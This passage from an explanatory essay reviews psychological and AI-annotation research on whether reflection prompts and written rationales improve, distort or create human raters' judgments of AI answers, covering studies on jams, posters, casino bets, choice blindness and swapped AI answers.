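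Other research suggests that the form of the justification matters. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017), in which asking workers to explain their labels in their own words did not by itself make the labels more accurate. In a study by Drapeau and colleagues (2016), workers explained their answer, read an argument for the opposite one and could then reconsider. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it further.

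Two studies of crowd fact-checking had conflicting results. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that workers made fewer errors on statements where more of the justifications copied text from the source. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) found fewer errors where more of the justifications used the workers' own words, though the two kinds of justification scored almost the same on an overall measure of quality (.624 for own words and .621 for the rest). Workers in both studies chose how to write their justifications, so the results may reflect different habits among careful workers, and neither study shows that quoting is better than paraphrasing.

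Asking raters for quotations introduces other biases. Kutlu and colleagues asked for whole sentences partly because they feared that workers who only had to supply keywords would call any page relevant if it contained the search terms. Wilson and Schooler had a similar worry about features that are easy to put into words. A quotation also can't prove that something is missing, because the missing information might be elsewhere on the page. A rater who thinks an AI answer should have included a warning therefore can't show the omission with a quotation, as they could a false date.

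People can also improve their judgments by revisiting them, without writing a justification. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), human annotators did better on a second, reflective pass in all three tasks, none of which involved rating AI answers. The gains were 4.7% and 6.0% on two tasks with objective answers and 17.8% on a film-rating task that the researchers call subjective. The film task was not purely a matter of taste, because it had a standard for scoring people's answers. Seeing each item a second time might also have helped even without reflection.

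### Looking for reasons against one's view

A prompt can also ask people to look for evidence that they are wrong. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). People chose between two possible answers to each general-knowledge question and estimated the probability that their choice was right. They tended to be overconfident, which would mean, for example, that fewer than 80% of the answers they called 80% certain were correct.

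In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, people had to list reasons for and against each answer before choosing. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In the second, people chose first and then wrote a reason supporting their choice, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the choice reduced overconfidence, but writing only a supporting reason did not. The researchers concluded that people normally look for evidence in favour of the answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it.

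The second experiment could improve only people's confidence, since they had already committed to an answer. Similarly, a rater who prefers AI answer B might have to write one reason why answer A could be better. The rater might still choose B, but change "much better" to "slightly better".

In *Considering the Opposite*, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) compared two instructions meant to reduce bias in how people judge evidence. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one that it doesn't. Without special instructions, students thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted, and reading the mixed evidence made their views more extreme. Asking students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference, but the bias largely disappeared when other students had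 to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

A second experiment found a similar advantage when people tested an impression of someone's personality. These results suggest that "think carefully and be fair" is a weak prompt because people believe they already do. Asking "Would you accept this argument if it went against you?" gives them something specific to do.

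None of these studies used AI answers, but some ratings of AI answers involve the same bias. If an AI tells a user they were right in a quarrel, the user has a motive to find the answer convincing. Asking whether they would rate it as highly if it had sided with the other person is similar to what Lord and colleagues did. Someone comparing two recipes probably has no position to defend, so the question has less bias to correct. Covering both sides also doesn't guarantee a better judgment. Wilson and Schooler's students could list dislikes as well as likes, and they still ended up further from expert taste.

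### Having to justify a judgment to someone else

The workers who quoted web pages had reason to think someone might check their work, but Wilson and Schooler's students did not. The two sets of experiments therefore differ both in what people wrote and in accountability, which is the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify their judgments to others. They found that this expectation improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to think hard and criticize their own reasoning if, before forming an opinion, they learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and wants to know how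 people reached the judgment, not just what they decided. People tend to agree with an audience whose views they know, and to defend a position they have already committed to.

An experiment by Tetlock (1983) shows why it matters when people are told they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read evidence for and against the defendant in a criminal case, in different orders. Those who didn't expect to justify their judgment gave too much weight to what they read first, and so did those who were told only after reading the evidence. Those who knew from the start did not show this bias.

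Accountability can also make people use information they should ignore. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from useful facts, such as how many hours the students worked, mixed with irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts made the predictions less extreme, especially when people expected to justify themselves. A rater who must defend a rating might likewise mention every feature of an AI answer and give too much weight to the trivial ones, as students did when they had to assess every detail of a course.

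This research suggests telling raters of AI answers, before they read anything, that they will have to write a rationale, and giving them no hint of the preferred result. Hiding the preferred result may be difficult with professional raters, who often follow a company's guidelines and depend on that company for more work. They might write whatever they think the company wants to read.

### Reflecting in conversation

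Unlike a written prompt, which is the same for everyone, a conversation can respond to what a person has just said. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used GPT-3.5 to hold such conversations with 30 people. They wanted to build a separate reward model for each person instead of averaging everyone's preferences.

In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent collect apples on a small grid where four agents each owned an orchard. They decided whether the agent behaved "respectfully". In the second study, nine people considered dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. Both studies concern the behaviour of AI agents, not the quality of written answers.

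The system grouped similar examples and showed the person a typical one from each group. The person explained what was or wasn't respectful about each one. The system then used GPT-3.5 to guess which features the person was using and suggest others they might have overlooked, such as whether the agent picked up rubbish before apples. The person could accept or reject these suggestions and, if their view had changed, revisit the examples.

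The system next looked for the example it was least sure about. If the model gives a probability p₁ that the person would call the behaviour respectful and p₀ that they would not, its uncertainty is:

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

Probabilities of .55 and .45 give an uncertainty of .9, while .95 and .05 give .1. The system asked the person to explain the most uncertain example, then used the whole conversation to predict their other judgments.

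After the conversation, people labelled 50 examples themselves. Blair and colleagues tested the system's predictions on 20 of these and compared the results with those of a similar system that received people's explanations of examples without a reflective dialogue. In the first study, average accuracy was 68% with the dialogue and 59% without. This was balanced accuracy, which stops a system from scoring well by always giving the more common label. In the second study, it was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without, but the study had only nine people, so the gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

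These figures measure how well the AI model predicted people's labels, not how good the labels were. Everyone labelled the test examples once, after the dialogue, so there are no earlier labels to compare. If the system persuaded someone that collecting rubbish was respectful, and that person then used rubbish as a criterion, the prediction would look more accurate. The gain may therefore show only that people were consistent with what they had just said. The dialogue also gave the model more text about each person, which could improve its predictions even if nobody's judgment changed.

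Several people said that the examples and suggestions had broadened their idea of respect. They may have noticed something they already cared about, or they may have adopted a criterion because the system offered it. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study and one of the nine in the second changed their minds enough to go back over the examples.

Ordinary labelling sometimes worked better than conversation. In the driving study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels predicted their other choices with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the dialogue system. But the dialogue system needed only six examples, and in the apple study it did better than the networks trained on 30 labels.

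### Guided reflection and writing alone

An October 2026 experiment more directly compares two ways of reflecting, though it concerns policy views, not ratings of AI answers. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

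Everyone read a neutral introduction and stated a view. For the next seven minutes, some people talked to an AI chatbot that asked them about their views, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered the same kinds of question in writing, without a chatbot. A control group watched an unrelated video. The groups then held their discussions by text chat.

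Li and colleagues used an AI model to score the discussions on qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. Discussions scored higher after the chatbot than after the video (d = .31) or solitary writing (d = .27). These differences, measured in standard deviations, are small to moderate. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members initially disagreed.

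Writing alone did not detectably improve discussions compared with watching the video. It made people less sure that they understood the policy, which may be a healthy correction, but it also made their views slightly more extreme (d = .14). Li and colleagues treat this last finding as exploratory, and with p = .041 it could easily be due to chance.

The writing task included a question about how an opponent might reason, so asking people to consider the other side was not enough to improve the discussion. Unlike a written question, a chatbot can follow up when someone gives a lazy answer. The chatbot may also have helped just by giving people seven minutes of practice at discussing the policy in text chat.

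Before the group discussion, 30% of people who used the chatbot had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount. Guided reflection seems to have brought forward some of the rethinking that would have happened in discussion anyway. People usually rate AI answers alone, without a later discussion to prompt that rethinking. The experiment had no answer key, so it could not test whether better discussion led to more accurate opinions.

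### Written rationales in studies of AI preferences

Some researchers already require written rationales when people compare AI text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people from leading creative-writing programmes and 516 other readers with college degrees to compare passages by AI models and human writers. Readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences based on the text.

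Chakrabarty and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. A choice alone doesn't show why the reader made it, such as their values or a near-tie between the passages. Rationales also help to identify readers who choose at random. The researchers flagged people whose explanations were generic, off-topic or inconsistent with their choice, and excluded people who used AI to write them. This screening can improve a dataset even if writing a rationale never improves anyone's judgment. But rationales are more useful for catching inattention than for explaining preferences, because they are poor evidence of what caused a choice.

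The evidence for the rule comes mostly from other kinds of work. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite McDonnell and colleagues, who studied the relevance of web pages, and Just and colleagues (2024), who added machine-written rationales to existing preference data and found that AI models learned better from it. Machine-written rationales can't show how writing a rationale affects people. The belief that writing one helps is older than AI chatbots and older than good evidence about rating them. *e-ViL* (2021), a project on explaining the relationship between images and sentences, said that having to write an explanation probably made workers label more carefully, but did not test this.

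Ordinary college-educated readers agreed little about literary quality even though they had to give rationales. Their agreement ranged from .08 to .26 on the kappa scale used in the web-page study, while agreement among trained writers ranged from .41 to .67. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected ordinary readers to have diverse tastes. Because everyone who rated the passages had to give a rationale, we can't tell from these figures whether the requirement affected agreement, or in which direction.

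Better instructions have raised agreement among annotators on more objective questions about AI answers. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for AI systems that handle images, reports that all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct in 61% of cases before the instructions were improved and in 75% afterward. This supports the idea that wording matters, but clearer instructions don't necessarily ask people to reflect, and annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

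Other AI studies leave written explanations optional. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two AI answers and could add notes. Ten repeated some of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. With ratings this inconsistent, a prompt to explain them could help considerably. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to write rationales or not, then compare how often each group repeats its choices and how often it notices errors.

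## The view that reflection creates a new judgment

The first two views both assume that a rater already has an opinion of an AI answer before reflecting on it. In the example of the two answers about shorter working hours, the rater began with certain weights for fit and structure, and the prompt changed them. On the third view, raters often have no such weights beforehand. Someone who has just read two unfamiliar answers may want advice that is correct and easy to follow, but may never have decided how much each of these matters in such a case. A question about the user's situation could lead them to give fit a weight of .7 and prefer answer A, while a question about readability could lead them to give it .4 and prefer B. Either question would help create the rater's opinion, because there was no earlier one to uncover or distort.

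In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic illustrates the difference by quoting a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks research on preferences mostly supports the third umpire. Nearly all of that research concerns things like stockings, gambles and faces, but one recent experiment used AI answers.

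### Identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who later studied jams and posters, argued that people often don't know what caused their choices. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. All four were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

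Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain a choice seldom look back at how they made it and instead pick a plausible cause, such as a fabric's knit or weave. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea with a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor. They varied five details, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating.

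These estimates had a correlation of .94 with the details' real effects on ratings of her intelligence, but −.31 for ratings of how likeable she was and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. Other people, who guessed how such details would affect someone without seeing the application, were about as accurate on every rating. Participants therefore seem to have relied on common knowledge of what ought to matter, which predicts judgments of intelligence much better than it predicts liking.

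If the same is true of AI answers, a rater who writes "the date is wrong" is probably describing a real influence on the rating. The comment "I found the tone cold" deserves less trust, because the rater may have disliked the answer overall before judging its tone. Nisbett and Wilson found this kind of mistake in another study, where students watched either a warm or a cold version of the same teacher. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent more and believed the accent had lowered their opinion of him.

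The stockings are a special case because there was no difference in quality to judge. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptical readings of the study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. Wilson's later argument about jams and posters relies on the assumption that people can really like something without knowing why. So the study only partly supports the third view, because it shows that people can make up reasons for their preferences but not that they usually make up the preferences themselves.

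### Two bets and two ways of asking

Stronger evidence that the preference itself can depend on the question comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. It included these two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

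Both bets are worth an average of 9 chips, and people split about evenly when choosing between them. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Researchers call this a preference reversal.

According to Slovic, reversals happen mainly because a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts people could win, whereas choosing draws more attention to the odds. In a later experiment, replacing cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%. Several economists tried and failed to eliminate reversals by raising the stakes and explaining the task better. Reversals did disappear in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly,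 received feedback and faced a heavy penalty for inconsistency.

Similar effects occur without gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they work out a number.

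If people who rate AI answers behave like the people in these experiments, they could choose one answer in a pairwise comparison but give the other a higher score, even with no reflection prompt. A reflection prompt would then be one more way of asking for a judgment, and there would be no special reason to think it reveals what the rater thought all along.

In a 1991 article on measuring people's values, subtitled "Is There Anything in There?", Baruch Fischhoff argued that the answer depends on the subject. People may have ready-made values for familiar matters, but they have to work out the rest from more basic ones. Fischhoff (2005) later applied this idea to surveys about the environment. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) adds that people look for cues as they work out their values, and that these cues may be helpful, indifferent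 or manipulative.

This claim is more moderate than the third umpire's. A person who asks an AI assistant about a tax form already has some firm basic values, such as not wanting to pay a fine, but may not have a view on whether a cautious answer with six caveats is better than a direct one with none. A reflection prompt gives them a cue for forming that view, as the dialogue system did when it suggested new meanings of "respectful" to its users.

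### Swapped faces

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to observe individual people making up reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times with each participant, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

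Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. In most other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings. Some explanations still fitted the original choice. One woman said she had picked a face because it was smiling, but the face in her hand was not. Johansson and colleagues called it choice blindness when people miss such a swap and give reasons for the option they did not choose.

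Choice blindness may also alter what people like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that earlier studies found people liked the swapped-in option more just seconds later. This is closer to the creation of a preference than anything in the stockings study. But these people both received false information about their choice and gave reasons for it, so giving reasons may not have caused the change.

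### Swapped AI answers

Of these experiments, only *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used AI answers. Fifty people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies, each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Each answer had at most 500 characters. After ten of the choices, they were asked to justify their choice in writing on a new page, which showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

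Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. The justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as long to write. Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| Kind of justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected: the person says the answer is the wrong one | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
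| Accepted: it describes the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% | praise for a list of steps that only the swapped-in answer had |
| Recall: it describes the answer the person really chose | 69 | 34.5% | praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer had |
| Generic: it could describe either answer | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

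AI models did the initial sorting. Wu then checked the results by hand and had other models review the accepted cases, but acknowledges that human coding of a sample would make the categories more trustworthy. It was easy to tell whether someone had objected to the swap, so the 9% figure is more reliable than the split among the other three categories.

Wu also compared participants' choices with the dataset's existing labels and found that they agreed only 56.1% of the time. Guessing would produce 50%, and the dataset's creators had agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time. Low agreement could mean that people make up their preferences on the spot, or that they have firm preferences that differ. The dataset's creators did little to make annotators apply the same standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes their statement that they mostly let workers interpret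 "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". To tell unsettled preferences from differing ones, researchers would have to ask the same person twice.

### What follows from a missed swap

Wu concludes that training data from human ratings suffer from a "preference construction problem". The experiment strongly supports a narrower conclusion, that a fluent rationale is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. If people can justify an answer they rejected as readily as one they chose, a company can't learn their real reasons just by reading their explanations.

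The 69 recall justifications suggest that many participants had a real preference to begin with, since they described the answer they had originally chosen even though the screen displayed a different one. The 42 accepted justifications, about a fifth of the swaps, are the clearest cases of people building reasons from the answer on the screen. The 71 generic justifications are compatible with a firm preference, a weak one or none.

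The studies also differ in when people gave their reasons. Wu's participants wrote theirs after choosing, when the rating a company would use was already on record, so the reasons couldn't have affected it. In the poster study, people wrote their reasons first, and those reasons closely matched their later ratings (a correlation of .93). Wu's result therefore doesn't show that asking for reasons before a rating changes the rating, let alone makes it worse. Wu recommends trying procedures in which raters state their criteria before choosing, which would be a kind of reflection prompt.

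Wu also trained reward models on data in which some labels had been deliberately reversed. With 10% of labels reversed, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most companies to notice. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which carries the useful signal, halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. Bad labels can therefore do damage that accuracy barely reflects, but these results don't show how many labels are bad in ordinary annotation work. Nobody swaps raters' choices there, and a person who would miss a swap may still have recorded the right preference.

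### Other reasons for not objecting

Some participants may not have read the justification page. They had just read both answers, and when the page appeared less than a second after they chose, they had every reason to think it contained the answer they had picked. Someone writing from memory would produce a recall justification and someone in a hurry a generic one, and either would count as a missed swap. Inattention explains the accepted justifications less easily, because their writers must have read at least part of the new text.

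Others may have noticed something odd but trusted the website more than their memory. The heading identified this answer as the one they had selected, and clicking the wrong button is a common mistake. Accepting the heading was therefore reasonable, and is weak evidence of how strongly they had preferred the other answer.

People may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had not objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid workers who need good approval ratings to get more work might well avoid telling a researcher that the study is broken.

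Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this explanation by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants chose between two photographs or two faces, and the computer swapped eight of their 30 choices. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything, and many later reported noticing swaps they had not mentioned. Participants were also more likely to detect a swap when the two pictures differed more in quality. Johansson and colleagues had found no such effect when they varied how similar the faces looked.

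Grassi and colleagues may overstate their evidence for silent detection when they call it conclusive. A widened pupil shows that something was unexpected, but not necessarily that the person knew what it was, and some of their comparisons rest on very few people. Still, together with the participants' own reports, the pupil data make it hard to treat every missed swap as a sign that the person had lost track of their preference.

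Wu replies that the distinction makes no difference to a company, because annotation platforms collect labels and don't measure raters' pupils. That is a fair point about data quality. But the distinction is crucial to the third view, because a rater who notices a swap and says nothing still has the opinion that is missing according to this view.

### Stable preferences and well-made ones

At least some preferences between AI answers last longer than a few minutes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people repeat comparisons after three days. When people had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". "About the same" was also an option, so someone answering at random would have picked the same side only about 40% of the time. Even the weak preferences were therefore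 more than noise. Strong preferences seemed more stable, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

These results suggest that the third view is true of only some ratings. A rater who spots a dangerous instruction in a medical answer presumably forms a firm opinion at once, without a reflection prompt. The view is more plausible when two answers are about equally good, or when they differ in qualities that the rater has never had to weigh against each other.

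A constructed preference can also be a good one. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, compare values to concepts. People form both by thinking, so they can form either one well or badly. Someone who says that all apples are red has generalized too quickly, and perhaps so has someone who says that no benefit could ever justify cutting down an old forest.

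In their first experiment, 50 students heard 13 such cases and said which actions they would never accept, however great the benefits. Leshner then asked them to think of benefits that would make the action acceptable. Students found a counterexample for about half of the values they had called absolute, but changed their minds in only about a tenth of cases overall. A student who softens an absolute rule after remembering that a forest plant might cure malaria seems to have improved the judgment by considering something they had overlooked. But in making the request, Leshner told students that some of their answers might not be "really protected values", and a few may have changed their answers to please the interviewer.

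Slovic makes a related point about patients choosing a treatment. If their preferences form during the conversation with a doctor, very different justifications can be equally legitimate, provided the patient has thought them through. On this account, a reflection prompt should be judged by whether it makes the rater consider the relevant facts and whether it pushes them towards one answer. Agreement with the momentary rating matters much less, because that rating was also constructed, only faster and from whatever cues were on the screen.

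### Telling the three views apart

A change in ratings after a prompt fits all three views, so researchers would need a more elaborate experiment to tell them apart. Suppose raters judge the same pairs of AI answers twice without a prompt, a week apart. Each rater then gets one of two prompts at random, "How well does each answer fit this user's situation?" or "How easy is each answer to follow?" A month later, they rate the same pairs again without a prompt.

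| | If reflection makes ratings worse | If reflection makes ratings better | If reflection creates the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two unprompted ratings | mostly agree | mostly agree, but share some errors | often disagree, especially on close pairs |
| Ratings after the two prompts | move away from a settled preference | move closer together as people find the same faults | move apart, depending on the prompt |
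| Ratings a month later | return to where they began | keep the corrections | have no fixed point to return to |

The last row is the weakest test of the third view, which is consistent with almost any result there. A new judgment might last because the rater now holds it, or disappear because the rater constructs another one when asked again. The first two rows test the view better. If people gave the same unprompted rating every time, and both prompts led them to the same revised rating, there would be little reason to say that the prompts had created their opinions.

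In the poster study, students who had listed reasons were less satisfied with their posters weeks later, which is partial evidence against the third view. If writing reasons had created a new liking for the cat posters, the students who took one home should have been as content as anyone else. Slovic even suggests that a strong rationale might protect people from regret. The students' lower satisfaction is what we would expect if they had older tastes to return to. But most students have looked at pictures all their lives and have had time to develop such tastes. Fewer people have a long-standing taste in explanations of pension rules, so a reflection prompt may create much more of their judgment of an AI answer on that subject.

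## How reliable the harm from listing reasons is, and when it appears

The jam and poster studies together had only 92 participants. Wilson and Schooler concluded from the jam study only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". That study has since become a popular story about the dangers of thinking too much. Its critics include the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who doubt that unconscious processes play much part in decisions, though they did not study AI answers either.

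### Objections to the jam study

In an extract from their book *Open Minded*, published by The MIT Press Reader, Newell and Shanks begin their objections by noting that the students' reasons closely matched their ratings. A student who praised a jam's fruitiness went on to rate it highly, so the students evidently knew what their ratings were based on, even if an expert would have used other criteria. The students may also have wanted to look consistent. Someone who has just complained about lumps, and suspects that a researcher will compare the two sheets, has a motive to rate the lumpy jam lower.

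Wilson's side can reply that their theory predicts the match between reasons and ratings, because it says that people adopt whatever attitude their reasons imply. The experimenter had also thrown the reasons away before the students gave their ratings, and a student in the poster study who only wanted to appear consistent could have taken the Monet without anyone seeing.

These precautions can't rule out a private wish to be consistent. People who have just written three nice things about a cat poster may feel bound by them even when nobody is watching. This would make little difference to a company that collects ratings, because the prompt would still have changed the rating.

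Newell and Shanks also object to when the students gave their reasons. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they had to explain tastes they were already starting to forget or mix up. They may have relied instead on features that are easy to name, such as chunkiness. A footnote in the original paper gives this some support. In an early version of the study, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts'.

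Newell and Shanks accept that five students are too few to settle anything. By a rough calculation, if five people each ranked five jams at random, their average correlation with the experts would fall between −.44 and +.44 about 95% of the time. The effect in the jam study was also .44, a drop from .55 to .11.

The control group also rated the jams from memory, so delay alone can't explain the difference, though it may have harmed the ratings of students who had to search their memories for reasons more. Delay is a poor explanation of the poster result, because those students sat about three metres from the posters while they wrote. Raters of AI answers usually have the answer on the screen when they write a rationale, so the poster study is the closer comparison.

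These details reflect a disagreement about how well people know the reasons for their judgments. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, review studies that compare the weights people say they give to attributes with the weights inferred statistically from their judgments. For 13 stockbrokers choosing shares, the correlation between the two sets was only .34. Newell and Shanks think such figures understate people's self-knowledge, partly because researchers tend to ask about the weights only once, after a long series of judgments.

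They prefer tests in which people have to recognise their own weights. In one, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 invented patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 charts of weights and picked the three that seemed closest to their own way of deciding. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Wilson could also cite this result, since the doctors missed their own chart about half the time.

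### What 43 students can show

In the poster study, the share of students who took home a painting was 32 percentage points lower in the reasons group, but a gap between two small groups is imprecise. The usual formula for its standard error is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ is the share in the control group (20/21), p₂ is the share in the reasons group (14/22), and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes (21 and 22). The standard error is about 11 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 54 points, so listing reasons may have turned as few as one in ten students away from the paintings, or more than half of them. This range is approximate because the formula is unreliable when groups are small and one percentage is close to 100.

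The finding about later satisfaction is no more precise. The two groups differed by .52 on the standardized scale, and the test Wilson and colleagues report implies an interval of about .06 to .98. A difference at the lower end would hardly be noticeable. Leaving out the first eight students, whom the researchers had phoned much later, barely changed the statistics.

Small studies also tend to overestimate effects when journals mostly publish significant results. With groups of this size, the gap in poster choices had to reach about 22 points to be significant. If the true gap were 15 points, most such studies would get a nonsignificant result and might never be published, while the published ones would report a gap well above 15. Nobody has shown that this happened with the poster study, but the observed 32-point gap is more likely to be too high than too low.

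### Replications

The obvious remedy is to repeat the experiments with many more people, but neither the jam study nor the poster study appears to have a published direct replication. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel recreated the jam tasting, but for a teaching video rather than as an independent test. Wilson and collaborators have found in several other experiments that analysing reasons changes attitudes. This makes a fluke less likely, but confirmation by researchers with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence.

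Schooler's related finding about describing faces, known as verbal overshadowing, has been tested much more rigorously. Many laboratories repeated the 1990 experiment under a plan registered in advance, and *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) combined the results.

In a replication across 31 laboratories, participants watched a 44-second film of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber, while others listed countries and their capitals. After a 20-minute crossword, everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. People who had written a description were 4 percentage points less likely to choose correctly than those who had listed countries (95% interval 1 to 7 points). The original experiment with the closest design had found a gap of 22 points.

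The organisers had put the tasks in the wrong order. In the original experiment, people did the unrelated task first and described the robber just before seeing the photographs. When 22 of the laboratories ran that version, the gap was 16 points (95% interval 12 to 20), compared with 25 in the original. All 22 found a difference in the same direction.

In the version with the smaller effect, none of the 31 laboratories found a difference clearly above zero by itself. Alogna and colleagues point out that anyone who simply counted successes and failures would have concluded that the effect was not real. A single replication of the jam study with 100 students would therefore prove little, whether it failed or succeeded.

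Verbal overshadowing is only indirect evidence about prompts that ask for reasons. People who describe a robber are reporting what they saw, whereas people who explain why they like a poster are looking for causes. A line-up also has a right answer, unlike a preference for a poster. Some of the effect may come from caution rather than worse memory. The robber was always in this line-up, but when people who had described him made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say he wasn't there.

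The replication, a large and carefully planned study, shows that putting something into words can harm a later judgment, and that timing can change the size of the harm fourfold. A reasons prompt normally comes immediately before the rating, which resembles the version with the larger effect. But changing the order altered both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so Alogna and colleagues can't say which one mattered.

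### Knowledge of the subject

If the harm is real, it probably doesn't affect everyone equally. Wilson and colleagues expected listing reasons to mislead people more if they knew little about art, so they divided the students in the poster study by how many art courses they had taken at school and university.

| | Fewer art courses, control | Fewer art courses, reasons | More art courses, control | More art courses, reasons |
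|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the paintings | 7.39 | 5.56 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Liking for the humorous posters | 3.63 | 6.08 | 4.17 | 4.97 |
| Satisfaction weeks later | +.21 | −.54 | +.14 | −.02 |

Among students who had taken fewer art courses, the control group liked the paintings 3.76 points more than the humorous posters, while the group that listed reasons slightly preferred the humorous posters. Among students who had taken more courses, both groups preferred the paintings, by 2.08 points in the control group and 1.53 in the reasons group. Later dissatisfaction was also concentrated among the less knowledgeable students who had listed reasons.

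These striking numbers come from only 35 students, because the first eight did not answer the question about courses. Wilson and colleagues found a clear difference in satisfaction when they compared the less knowledgeable reasons group with the other three groups combined (p < .01). A more direct test of whether the harm from listing reasons depended on students' knowledge was inconclusive (p = .14). They detected no effect of knowledge on which poster students took home.

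In an earlier experiment, Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) similarly found that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. This is probably because informed people's beliefs are consistent with each other. If nearly everything a person believes about a candidate is favourable, the reasons that come to mind are likely to be favourable too. Someone with mixed, half-formed beliefs may happen to think of the unfavourable ones.

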